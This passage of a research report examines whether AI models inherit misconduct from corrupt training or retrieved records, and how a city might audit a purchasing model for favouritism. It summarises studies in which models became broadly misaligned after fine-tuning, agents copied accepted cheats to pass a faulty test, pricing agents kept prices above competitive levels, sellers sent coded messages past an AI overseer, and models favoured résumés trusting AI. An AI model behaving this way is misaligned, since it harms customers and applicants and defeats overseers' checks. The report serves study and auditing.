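The rate depends on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

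Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither dataset produced broad misconduct on these questions, so flawed answers alone were not enough to cause it. This matters for corrupt records because they usually include an excuse for the conduct.

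### Why a narrow fault might spread

OpenAI researchers soon found the effect outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than the obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets reported to cause the effect.

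Training on bad examples can also make a model less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to what they call persona features. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and researchers can break it down into features, each of which tends to accompany a certain kind of text. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers could add it to the original GPT-4o without any training:

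new activity = old activity + strength × feature

This made the model misaligned, and subtracting the feature from a misaligned model suppressed the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models.

A plausible explanation is that the model has already learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to write like a malicious speaker, because doing so lowers the training loss. Malicious speakers also do other bad things, so the model's answers to unrelated questions change too.

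A rough calculation shows how this would apply to data that mix good and harmful answers, though models don't literally do this calculation. Suppose a careful adviser gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each harmful answer in the data multiplies the odds that the adviser is malicious by 50, while each good answer roughly halves them. One harmful answer therefore outweighs five good ones but not six, so the data are evidence of a malicious adviser only if more than about 15% of the answers are harmful. The 15% depends on invented numbers, but if the explanation is right, some such threshold should exist.

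### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in datasets of 6,000 examples to find the threshold for broad misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice, but not until 75% for insecure code.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with examples from code, finance, health and law. They report noticeable effects on moral conduct only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and no such effects for mixtures of good and bad code. However, their abstract, results and conclusion contradict one another about the effect of 10–25% wrong data, so the study is weak evidence about small shares of wrong examples.

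As mentioned earlier, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, by Hu and colleagues, found that 1% of bad data cut honesty by over 20%, but this was true of only one of the two models tested. When wrong medical answers made up 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, a Qwen model's honesty score fell 25% from its level before fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1's fell only 8%. On a separate test, Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. These rates go up and down too much to show a threshold.

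A low average rate of misaligned answers can also hide a higher rate on particular topics. In the follow-up paper *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), several of them from the original team, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, one of which mentions being bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In terms of the earlier calculation, the recipes are what we would expect from an adviser who is generally careful but malicious about fish.

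Mixing insecure code with harmless chat gave the same result. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in a Python template. Some of the effect remained with 5% insecure code.

The misconduct in an archive might cluster around one officer, one depot or one kind of emergency order. A model trained on that archive might then misbehave only when a request resembled those files, so testers who asked ordinary questions could miss the problem.

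Further training on good examples can remove most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from insecure code on secure code. After 120 to 200 examples (the study gives both numbers), it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat, which nearly eliminated misaligned answers to standard questions but left a rate of 0.41% with the Python template.

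### Records written by people

Language models wrote nearly all of this training data, while people wrote the emails, scoring sheets and award letters in most archives. This difference may determine whether training on archives changes a model's wider conduct.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on three sets of flawed human work: 6,000 insecure functions from real software, about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions, and 1,876 questions and answers that were unusable or broke OpenAI's content rules. For comparison, they also used good human work of similar kinds.

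Some models began to give misaligned answers after only five to ten training steps, but incoherent answers increased along with them. Once the researchers excluded model versions that were often incoherent, the misalignment score was below 1% for every dataset. Training on flawed human work led to only slightly more misaligned answers than training on good work, and not consistently. The feature associated with dubious characters was also not very active.

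Many of the answers that counted as misaligned were merely odd. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model trained on harmless code suggested asking politely, then putting up a sign, and then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

The exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which gave misaligned answers even when it was coherent. But its misalignment score was already 7% before this fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on harmless human data also raised the score.

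This is the most relevant evidence for institutional archives, and it is fairly reassuring. Still, most of the people who wrote the flawed code and maths presumably made honest mistakes, whereas an officer who invents a reason to reject a cheaper bid is deceiving somebody. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could have a broad effect.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found many about villains, manipulation and domination. They turned some of these into training examples by adding a suitable question and cleaning up the text. After training, the highest misalignment rate for any version of Gemma 3, the largest model they tested, was 4.6%, and 32% of that version's answers were incoherent.

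The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. The misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. For new examples based on random documents, the misalignment rate was 4.0%. So the dark content had a clear effect only after a model had rewritten it. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data caused emergent misalignment.

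How a company prepares its archive could affect the risk. Light editing seems harmless, since misaligned and incoherent answers both became rarer when GPT-4o made minimal changes to Wang and colleagues' human data. But if a developer asked a model to invent thousands of new examples based on a corrupt purchasing file, the result would be much closer to the experiments in which bad examples did change a model's wider conduct. It isn't yet known whether the question-and-answer format or the model's wording causes that change.

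### Differences between models, and stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code, using 240 prompts and two training runs for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B behaved worse than their secure-code copies in both runs, and three more models did so in one. GPT-4o, which they tested separately, showed the effect again.

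Other kinds of bad data may still affect most models. Vetter and colleagues trained four models with only 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and all four had misalignment rates of 17–35%. Insecure code seems to be a fairly weak trigger, and advice on choosing a supplier is arguably more like the harmful advice than the code. Larger models may be at greater risk, since the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently affected were among the largest they tested, with over 200 billion parameters each.

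Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any broad effect appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped training early enough to avoid the effect and still kept at least 90% of the task performance.

Stopping training early is useful to someone who worries about general dishonesty. But the model in this experiment that stopped at step 8 could still write insecure code, the task it was trained on. A purchasing model whose training stopped early would presumably still favour the officers' preferred firms.

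### Proper records in the wrong setting

Removing every corrupt file would not remove every risk, because proper conduct in one setting can be misconduct in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 appropriate answers about topics such as selecting farm animals by sex. When the models were then asked about equality between men and women, 29–51% of their answers were misaligned, up from 0.6–3.4% before training. In another experiment, training on advice to share research data led the models to handle app users' private data carelessly.

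General tests of misalignment barely detected these changes. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but 50 examples of handling private data properly largely solved the problem. It is hard to know in advance which settings need such examples.

Bakman and colleagues' experiment with an existing dataset is the closest to choosing a supplier. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the dataset, Dolly, which consists of questions and answers. Bakman and colleagues trained models on 391 of its examples that compare options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. They then asked the models which group of job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee. These models gave more misaligned answers about such groups than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly. Human-written data can therefore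 cause narrow harm, though it has not been shown to cause broad harm.

An archive may contain many emergency orders for which officers rightly skipped the tender and called a firm they trusted. A model trained on these records could recommend the same shortcut for a routine contract, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Precedents that a model reads at work

Bad examples can also reach a model after training. Some assistants search an organisation's files for similar past cases and add them to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, but the old cases can influence its answer.

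The best evidence comes from programming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to trick the tests and to report the problem if the task was impossible. In most experiments, the agent could also open a record of its teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted each piece.

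The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

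Agents copied the same cheating code far more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label, yet many still copied it when it was labeled "rejected". They seem to have been influenced both by seeing a method that worked and by a label that suggested the system approved of it.

A purchasing assistant that retrieves old tenders would be in a similar position. Suppose an officer split a large order into small ones to avoid holding a tender, and nobody objected. The file would show how to do this and that the organisation approved the payments. An auditor's note might help, but the 68% in the table suggests that labelling a bad precedent is not enough. Removing it from the searchable files seems safer, although Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

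The precedent had less influence once it was out of view. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same agent continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

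The effect may be weaker in purchasing, because an assistant can usually recommend a supplier without breaking a rule, whereas honest code always failed the faulty test. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's agents mostly repeated the kind of cheating they had seen rather than becoming dishonest in general. But bad examples in a prompt can have broader effects. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Afonin and colleagues in which examples from medicine and security caused broad misalignment at rates of 2–17%, while examples of insecure code caused none.

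### Rare, euphemistic and mixed misconduct

In many buyers' archives, corrupt awards are probably a small minority, and each one looks much like an honest award. The earlier calculation also applies to officers in place of advisers. Honest and corrupt officers both write that a firm "offered better quality". If they write it equally often, the sentence multiplies the odds that an officer is corrupt by 1, so even thousands of such sentences leave those odds unchanged. A model with medical knowledge can recognise subtly wrong health advice, but general knowledge can't reveal that an officer was a friend of the winner.

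The comparison dataset supports this reasoning. Its users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, which prevented the broad effect on standard questions. The protection may be incomplete. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and presented new questions as teaching material, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o was hardly affected.

Training on a typical buyer's files therefore seems unlikely to make a model generally dishonest. The model could still pick up favouritism, because it can learn from the awards alone that firm A usually wins, even if nothing in the files suggests that the officers did something wrong.

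A cartel member's archive is more worrying because it may show misconduct explicitly, in emails where rivals fixed their bids, and because most of the bids the firm submitted can be cover bids. Compared with the honest mistakes in Wang and colleagues' data, these files would be a much better test of whether human-written misconduct can spread to a model's wider conduct.

The rarity of bad examples does little to stop an assistant that looks up past cases from copying them. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% with no accepted cheats in the record to 86% with one. Search software looks for the files most similar to the request, so a question about an unusual exemption from the tender rules is likely to bring up the few cases in which an officer granted one.

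## AI agents that collude or play favourites without corrupt training records

A fine-tuned model's misconduct is evidence that it inherited the behaviour from its training records only if the base model behaves better in the same task with the same instructions. Base models often behave badly too. The earlier search experiments showed that existing models prefer some sellers to others. Researchers have since put general-purpose models in charge of simulated firms, governments and hiring decisions, and many kept prices high or favoured candidates for poor reasons, although none of these models had trained on a corrupt firm's files.

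### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Most of the market experiments reuse a game from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, round after round. Each unit costs 1.00 to make. If each firm chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist owning both would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Their algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and they punished price cuts before gradually returning to high prices.

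In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 the same job. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. In one, they warned the agent not to undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

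With the reminder, prices averaged 1.69, or 15% above the competitive level. With the warning, they were even higher, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and the firms' combined profits were close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the warning. Prices averaged 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level.

GPT-4's notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. The researchers tested whether this affected its prices by rewinding the runs, replacing the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and having it set prices again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by almost as much. Both changes are small compared with a monopolist's mark-up of 0.92, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of the result.

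Fish and colleagues do not establish what in GPT-4's training led it to avoid price wars. They think public documents about competition law, including cartel cases, may influence such models. If so, a general-purpose model may have learned about collusion from other firms' records before anyone gives it a particular firm's archive.

They also ran an auction, which is closer to a tender. Two bidders valued an item equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the full value. Whether the bidding looked collusive depended on a single clause in the instructions. When the agents were told that lower bids mean lower payments, their average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. When they were told instead that higher bids win more often, it was 0.6%.

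Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when they made demand unpredictable, gave one firm a better product or gave the two agents different instructions. They cite these results in reply to the objection that the markets are too simple, but accept that they didn't test many of the complications of real markets.

Garra (2026) found in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that wording had a similar but weaker effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, though not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and a competitor that entered at random lowered them further.

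### When competing agents differ

Real competitors may use different models, goals and data. To predict which differences matter, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, start from a standard argument about cartels. Suppose a firm earns 10 per round while both firms keep prices high, 8 under competition, and 14 in a round when it alone undercuts. If undercutting ends the arrangement for good, the firm gains 4 now and loses 2 in every later round. Whether that is worthwhile depends on its patience, meaning the value it places on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. Collusion lasts only if both firms have at least this much:

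minimum patience = (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 8) ≈ 0.67

If the rival notices undercutting only half the time, the threshold rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.8. Collusion should therefore be harder when one firm is impatient or can't see the other's prices.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, and set each agent's patience in its instructions.

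| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two agents that value only the current round | 1.47 | 0% |
| One of each | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

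Differences between the agents in patience or data cut the price increase by more than half. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model settled on a price level and the smaller one followed.

The last three rows understate the increase, because the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The study's demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the increases are 46%, 23% and 15%. More competitors still helped, but even five agents charged well above the competitive level. (Their prices never settled, so the 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the last round.)

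The effects went in the same direction in GPT-5-mini, but the prices were more extreme. Two patient agents charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that they gave up profit. When agents had unequal patience or data, prices were still 36–42% above the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient agents to avoid collusion, the price dropped to 1.04, which is barely above cost and so low that few real firms could survive on it.

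### Whether the agents punish a price cut

Some agents may set prices like 2.31 simply because they are bad at pricing. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high prices amount to collusion only if someone punishes a firm that undercuts. To test for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original market.

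The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward small models for the profits they earned, and varied the rival each model trained against. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B. After training against copies of itself, it added a fixed mark-up to its cost, close to the competitive level, and ignored its rival. After training against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high. Two copies of this version each charged about 2.00, but neither responded when the other cut its price, so undercutting would have been profitable.

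A third version trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, and learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this version also charged about 2.00 and earned almost the same profits as the previous pair. But they matched a 10% cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Someone who saw only the prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart. A developer who trains a bidding agent in a simulated market could teach it either habit by choosing its rivals, without using an archive.

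Of nine models that Tran and Yu tested without training or instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. This result is weaker than Fish and colleagues' for the same model, but Tran and Yu ran only eight sessions with it, each lasting 100 rounds instead of 300.

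Tran and Yu also question part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with agents rewarding and punishing each other. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent they had told to care only about the current round, so it had no reason to punish its rival. Honest competitors' prices also move together, since a firm's best price is lower when its rival charges less.

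Keppo and colleagues argue instead that high prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them, and that nobody can verify how human executives reason either. They seem right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause, since breaking up coordination won't help if each agent is miscalculating alone. An auditor looking for inheritance can use either measure, as long as they apply the same one to the base model and the fine-tuned model.

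### Messages, oversight and pressure for profit

Unlike the agents in those experiments, the sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) could message one another. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, and the comparison of trading with and without messages used ten sessions.

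| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages appear to have raised prices, but the 95% intervals for the first two prices overlap. Profits were lower with messages, so the sellers must have sold fewer lots. The difference was clearer in the sellers' written reasoning, which another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated as more coordinated when they could send messages.

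Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with five lots for sale and five buyers, supply equals demand at any price from $80 to $100. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than whether a price is above $90.

Under oversight, the sellers knew that an AI overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licences for colluding. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, the software limited them to five characters per message. Some kept trying to coordinate, for example by sending a single downward arrow. Oversight still lowered prices, but not when the sellers were under pressure to make a profit.

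The pressure came from a fictional chief executive, who told each seller that management was tracking its average trade price and would decommission it if its margins were poor. A seller could comply by refusing low offers, without coordinating with anyone, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen target can raise prices, but weaker evidence that such a target causes collusion.

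### Simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament. They compared three sets of rules, labelled "communist", "socialist" and "us_federal", which differed in how concentrated power was and who oversaw it. The labels refer to simplified scenarios, not real countries.

They defined corruption as the abuse of entrusted power for private benefit, which could be money, political advantage or status. Their 14 categories include favouritism and collusion in procurement. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not one of the models playing the institutions, read the transcripts in segments and scored each segment for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. The table shows the percentage of runs in which at least one segment passed the threshold for a core category, such as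 bribery, fraud or favouritism.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the rules mattered more than the model, except for models that were corrupt almost regardless of the rules. This holds for GPT-5-mini and Claude, whose combined corruption rate ranges from 15% to 51% depending on the rules, while their individual averages are 49% for GPT-5-mini and 23% for Claude. Across all six models, though, average rates vary more by model (23% to 100%) than by rules (57% to 74%). Each combination of model and rules was also run only 8 to 12 times, so Claude's 0% is compatible with a true rate of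 up to 31%. The scenarios also differed in their economies and number of agents, so it is hard to say which rule helped.

The AI judge is another weak point. On 200 segments that people also rated, it caught 74% of those that people considered corrupt, and people agreed with 82% of its flags. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their corruption rates are slightly too low. That may be true of segments, but a single false flag makes a whole run count as corrupt. With roughly 150 segments per run, a judge that wrongly flagged one honest segment in 200 would mark more than half of all honest runs as corrupt. Claude's low rates suggest that the judge made fewer false flags than this, at least under some rules.

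It is also unclear whether the judge counted only corruption by the agents themselves. One example of bribery in the study describes fuel syndicates bribing transport officers. A run could have counted as corrupt even if an agent had only reported such a crime in the fictional country.

Political labels might also have influenced the agents. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru removed them in a further test and saw a similar pattern, but only with GPT-5-mini. They leave open whether the results depend on the simulation software, which also determined the outcomes of the agents' actions.

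### Evaluators that favour trust in AI

A model can also favour applicants for an attitude that has little to do with the job. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the personal introductions of 566 real résumés in four ways, leaving the qualifications unchanged. One version expressed trust in AI, one stressed checking its work and keeping people in charge, one mentioned using AI without taking a position, and one didn't mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé, with each pair presented in both orders.

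Each score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 50 means winning three-quarters of the comparisons if there are no ties. The trusting version beat the sceptical one in all seven models, with scores from 42 to 81, but its scores against the neutral version ranged from −34 to 37. The résumé that didn't mention AI also beat the sceptical one, with scores from 6 to 62. The models therefore penalised caution about AI more consistently than they rewarded trust in it.

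Mao and colleagues accept that familiarity with AI may be a real qualification for some jobs, but they also found a preference in fields such as cooking and fitness for résumés that mentioned AI. When they compared different candidates, attitude had a limited effect relative to qualifications.

In a simulation, GPT-4o played company boards whose members all shared one attitude towards AI. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, such as an illegal plan or an arithmetic error, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%. Both kinds of board approved 97.5% of sound proposals. These results show how GPT-4o acts out the attitudes in its instructions, and real directors might vote differently.

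No one appears to have repeated the résumé test with suppliers. If the preference carries over, a bid that promises "AI-optimised scheduling" could beat one that promises human checks.

### Separating the model, the archive and the deployment

An audit has to separate three possible sources of misconduct. The first is the general model's earlier training, which leaves it with habits such as a reluctance to start price wars. The second is what the model learns from the organisation's records. The third is the deployment, which includes the model's instructions, incentives, rules and competitors. Agrawal and colleagues' sellers show how much the deployment can matter when the model stays the same.

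These sources can also reinforce one another. Suppose an auditor measures how far a bidding model's prices exceed the competitive level, with these invented results:

| | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to protect margins |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned on the archive | 12% | 30% |

With ordinary instructions, the archive adds only 2 percentage points, and most of the excess comes from the general model. Under pressure, the archive adds 14 points. An auditor who tested only with ordinary instructions would conclude that the archive has little effect, while one who tested only the fine-tuned model would attribute the whole 30% to either the archive or the pressure. The audit has to compare both models under the conditions in which the organisation will use them.

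A test of the archive's effect also has to use the same version of the general model throughout. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running. The paper recommends recording the model version, prompt and settings behind each decision. Without those records, an auditor could mistake the effect of a vendor's update for the effect of the archive.

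## How to audit a purchasing model for favouritism

A hypothetical city has fine-tuned a model on ten years of its contract awards and now uses it to compare offers and draft tender documents. Firm A won many of the old contracts, and prosecutors suspect a former purchasing officer of favouring it. The city wants to know whether its model also favours firm A and, if so, whether it learned to do so from the officer's files.

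All the city's numbers in this worked example are made up. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a real purchasing model. Most of the evidence on how well the method works comes from audits of models that evaluate job applicants, borrowers and academic papers.

### Step one: swap the names

For a name-swap test, the auditor prepares 400 pairs of offers that the model never saw in training, some from recent tenders and some written for the test. The offers in a pair are for the same contract and about equally good, but they differ in details such as price and delivery time. The auditor puts firm A's name on one offer and firm B's on the other, asks the model to choose, then swaps the names and asks again. A model that judges only the content will choose the same offer both times, while one that decides by the firm's name will choose whichever offer carries the name it favours.

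As in Song and colleagues' experiment, the auditor repeats both versions with the offers in reverse order, making four runs per pair, so that a habit of choosing the first offer doesn't look like a preference for a firm. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one thing decides all four runs of each pair:

| What the choice followed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Firm A's name | 60 |
| Firm B's name | 20 |
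| The content of the offers | 320 |

Firm A wins all four runs in 60 of the 400 pairs, none in 20, and two in each of the other 320. It therefore wins 55% of all runs and firm B wins 45%. The net effect is 10 percentage points, or (60 − 20) ÷ 400.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether chance could explain this. It leaves out the 320 pairs in which the names made no difference. If the model had no overall preference, each of the other 80 would be as likely to follow A's name as B's, so about 40 would follow A's, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The test statistic is

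(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 20

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more about 8 times in a million. Each pair counts only once, because four answers about the same two offers are not independent evidence.

For comparison, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used the test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically white or typically Black. The model, Gemma 3, approved 12 applications only under the white name and 10 only under the Black one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 83% of the time.

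When the model's choice follows the name in only a few pairs, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found that the common "exact" one is too cautious. In one of their medical examples, 22 patients' results changed, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact version gave p = 0.053, while the "mid-p" version, which they recommend, gave p = 0.035.

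A smaller effect needs many more pairs. Let d be the share of pairs that follow either name, and e the net effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, the usual formula is

pairs needed = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − e²)]² ÷ e²

In the city's test, d is 0.2, which gives these numbers:

| Net effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 155 |
| 5 points | about 625 |
| 2 points | about 3,900 |
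| 1 point | about 15,700 |

With 400 pairs, the city can reliably detect an effect of about 6 points or more, so finding no effect would not rule out a preference of 2 or 3 points. Detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many pairs.

The 10 points apply to close contests, where a name has the most influence. The effect would probably be smaller across all of the city's tenders. The auditor can also estimate what the preference might cost by raising A's price in small steps and repeating the test. If the two firms win equally often once A's price is 4% higher, then A's name offsets a 4% higher price.

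### Step two: run the same test on the base model

The base model may have favoured A before anyone trained it on the city's files, since Parikh and others found brand preferences in general-purpose models. The auditor therefore gives the base model the same 400 pairs and instructions. If it follows A's name in 30 pairs and B's in 18, the net effect is 3 percentage points, and fine-tuning on the archive added the other 7.

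McNemar's test on the base model gives 12² ÷ 48 = 3, which is not significant. This doesn't show that the base model has no preference, so the auditor can't attribute all 10 points to the archive. The auditor has to test the difference between the models by scoring each pair +1 if a model follows A's name, −1 if it follows B's and 0 otherwise, then subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's. If the two models' scores are unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 12.5 points. It would be narrower if the same pairs tended to sway both models in the same direction. The archive probably contributed to the preference, but 400 pairs are too few to estimate precisely how much.

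Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, show why it is worth comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. They had models judge 3,000 everyday moral dilemmas and compared the answers with those of people of higher and lower socioeconomic status. Nimble-9B, a fine-tuned model, agreed more often with the lower-status group, by 9.0 points, and so did its base model, by 8.7 points. Another fine-tuned model, Tev1-4B, leaned the same way by 7.9 points, but its base model had no such lean. Testing only the fine-tuned models would have missed this difference.

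The settings also have to match. Nimble's base model leaned towards the lower-status group only when the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, it approved of the behaviour in 93% of the dilemmas and leaned towards the higher-status group.

The base model must also be able to do the task. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a version of Gemma 3 without instruction training approved every mortgage application, however risky. Such a model would be useless for comparison because it would show no preference between names whatever the applications said. Auditors could detect this problem by testing the model on a few pairs of offers in which one is clearly better.

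### Step three: retrain without the suspect records

The base-model comparison can't show which records caused the 7 points, because honest awards to A could have had the same effect as corrupt ones. The city therefore trains a new copy of the model without the 1,000 tenders that the suspect officer handled. If the city suspects a particular period rather than a person, it can leave out the tenders from those years instead.

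This experiment needs a control. Leaving out 1,000 tenders gives the model less to learn from and removes many of A's wins, so the preference could weaken even if the officer was honest. The city should train another copy without 1,000 similar tenders that other officers handled, chosen so that A won equally many of them. The results might look like this:

| Model | Net effect in favour of A |
|---|---|
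| Base model | 3 points |
| Trained on the full archive | 10 points |
| Trained without the suspect officer's tenders | 4 points |
| Trained without similar tenders from other officers | 9 points |

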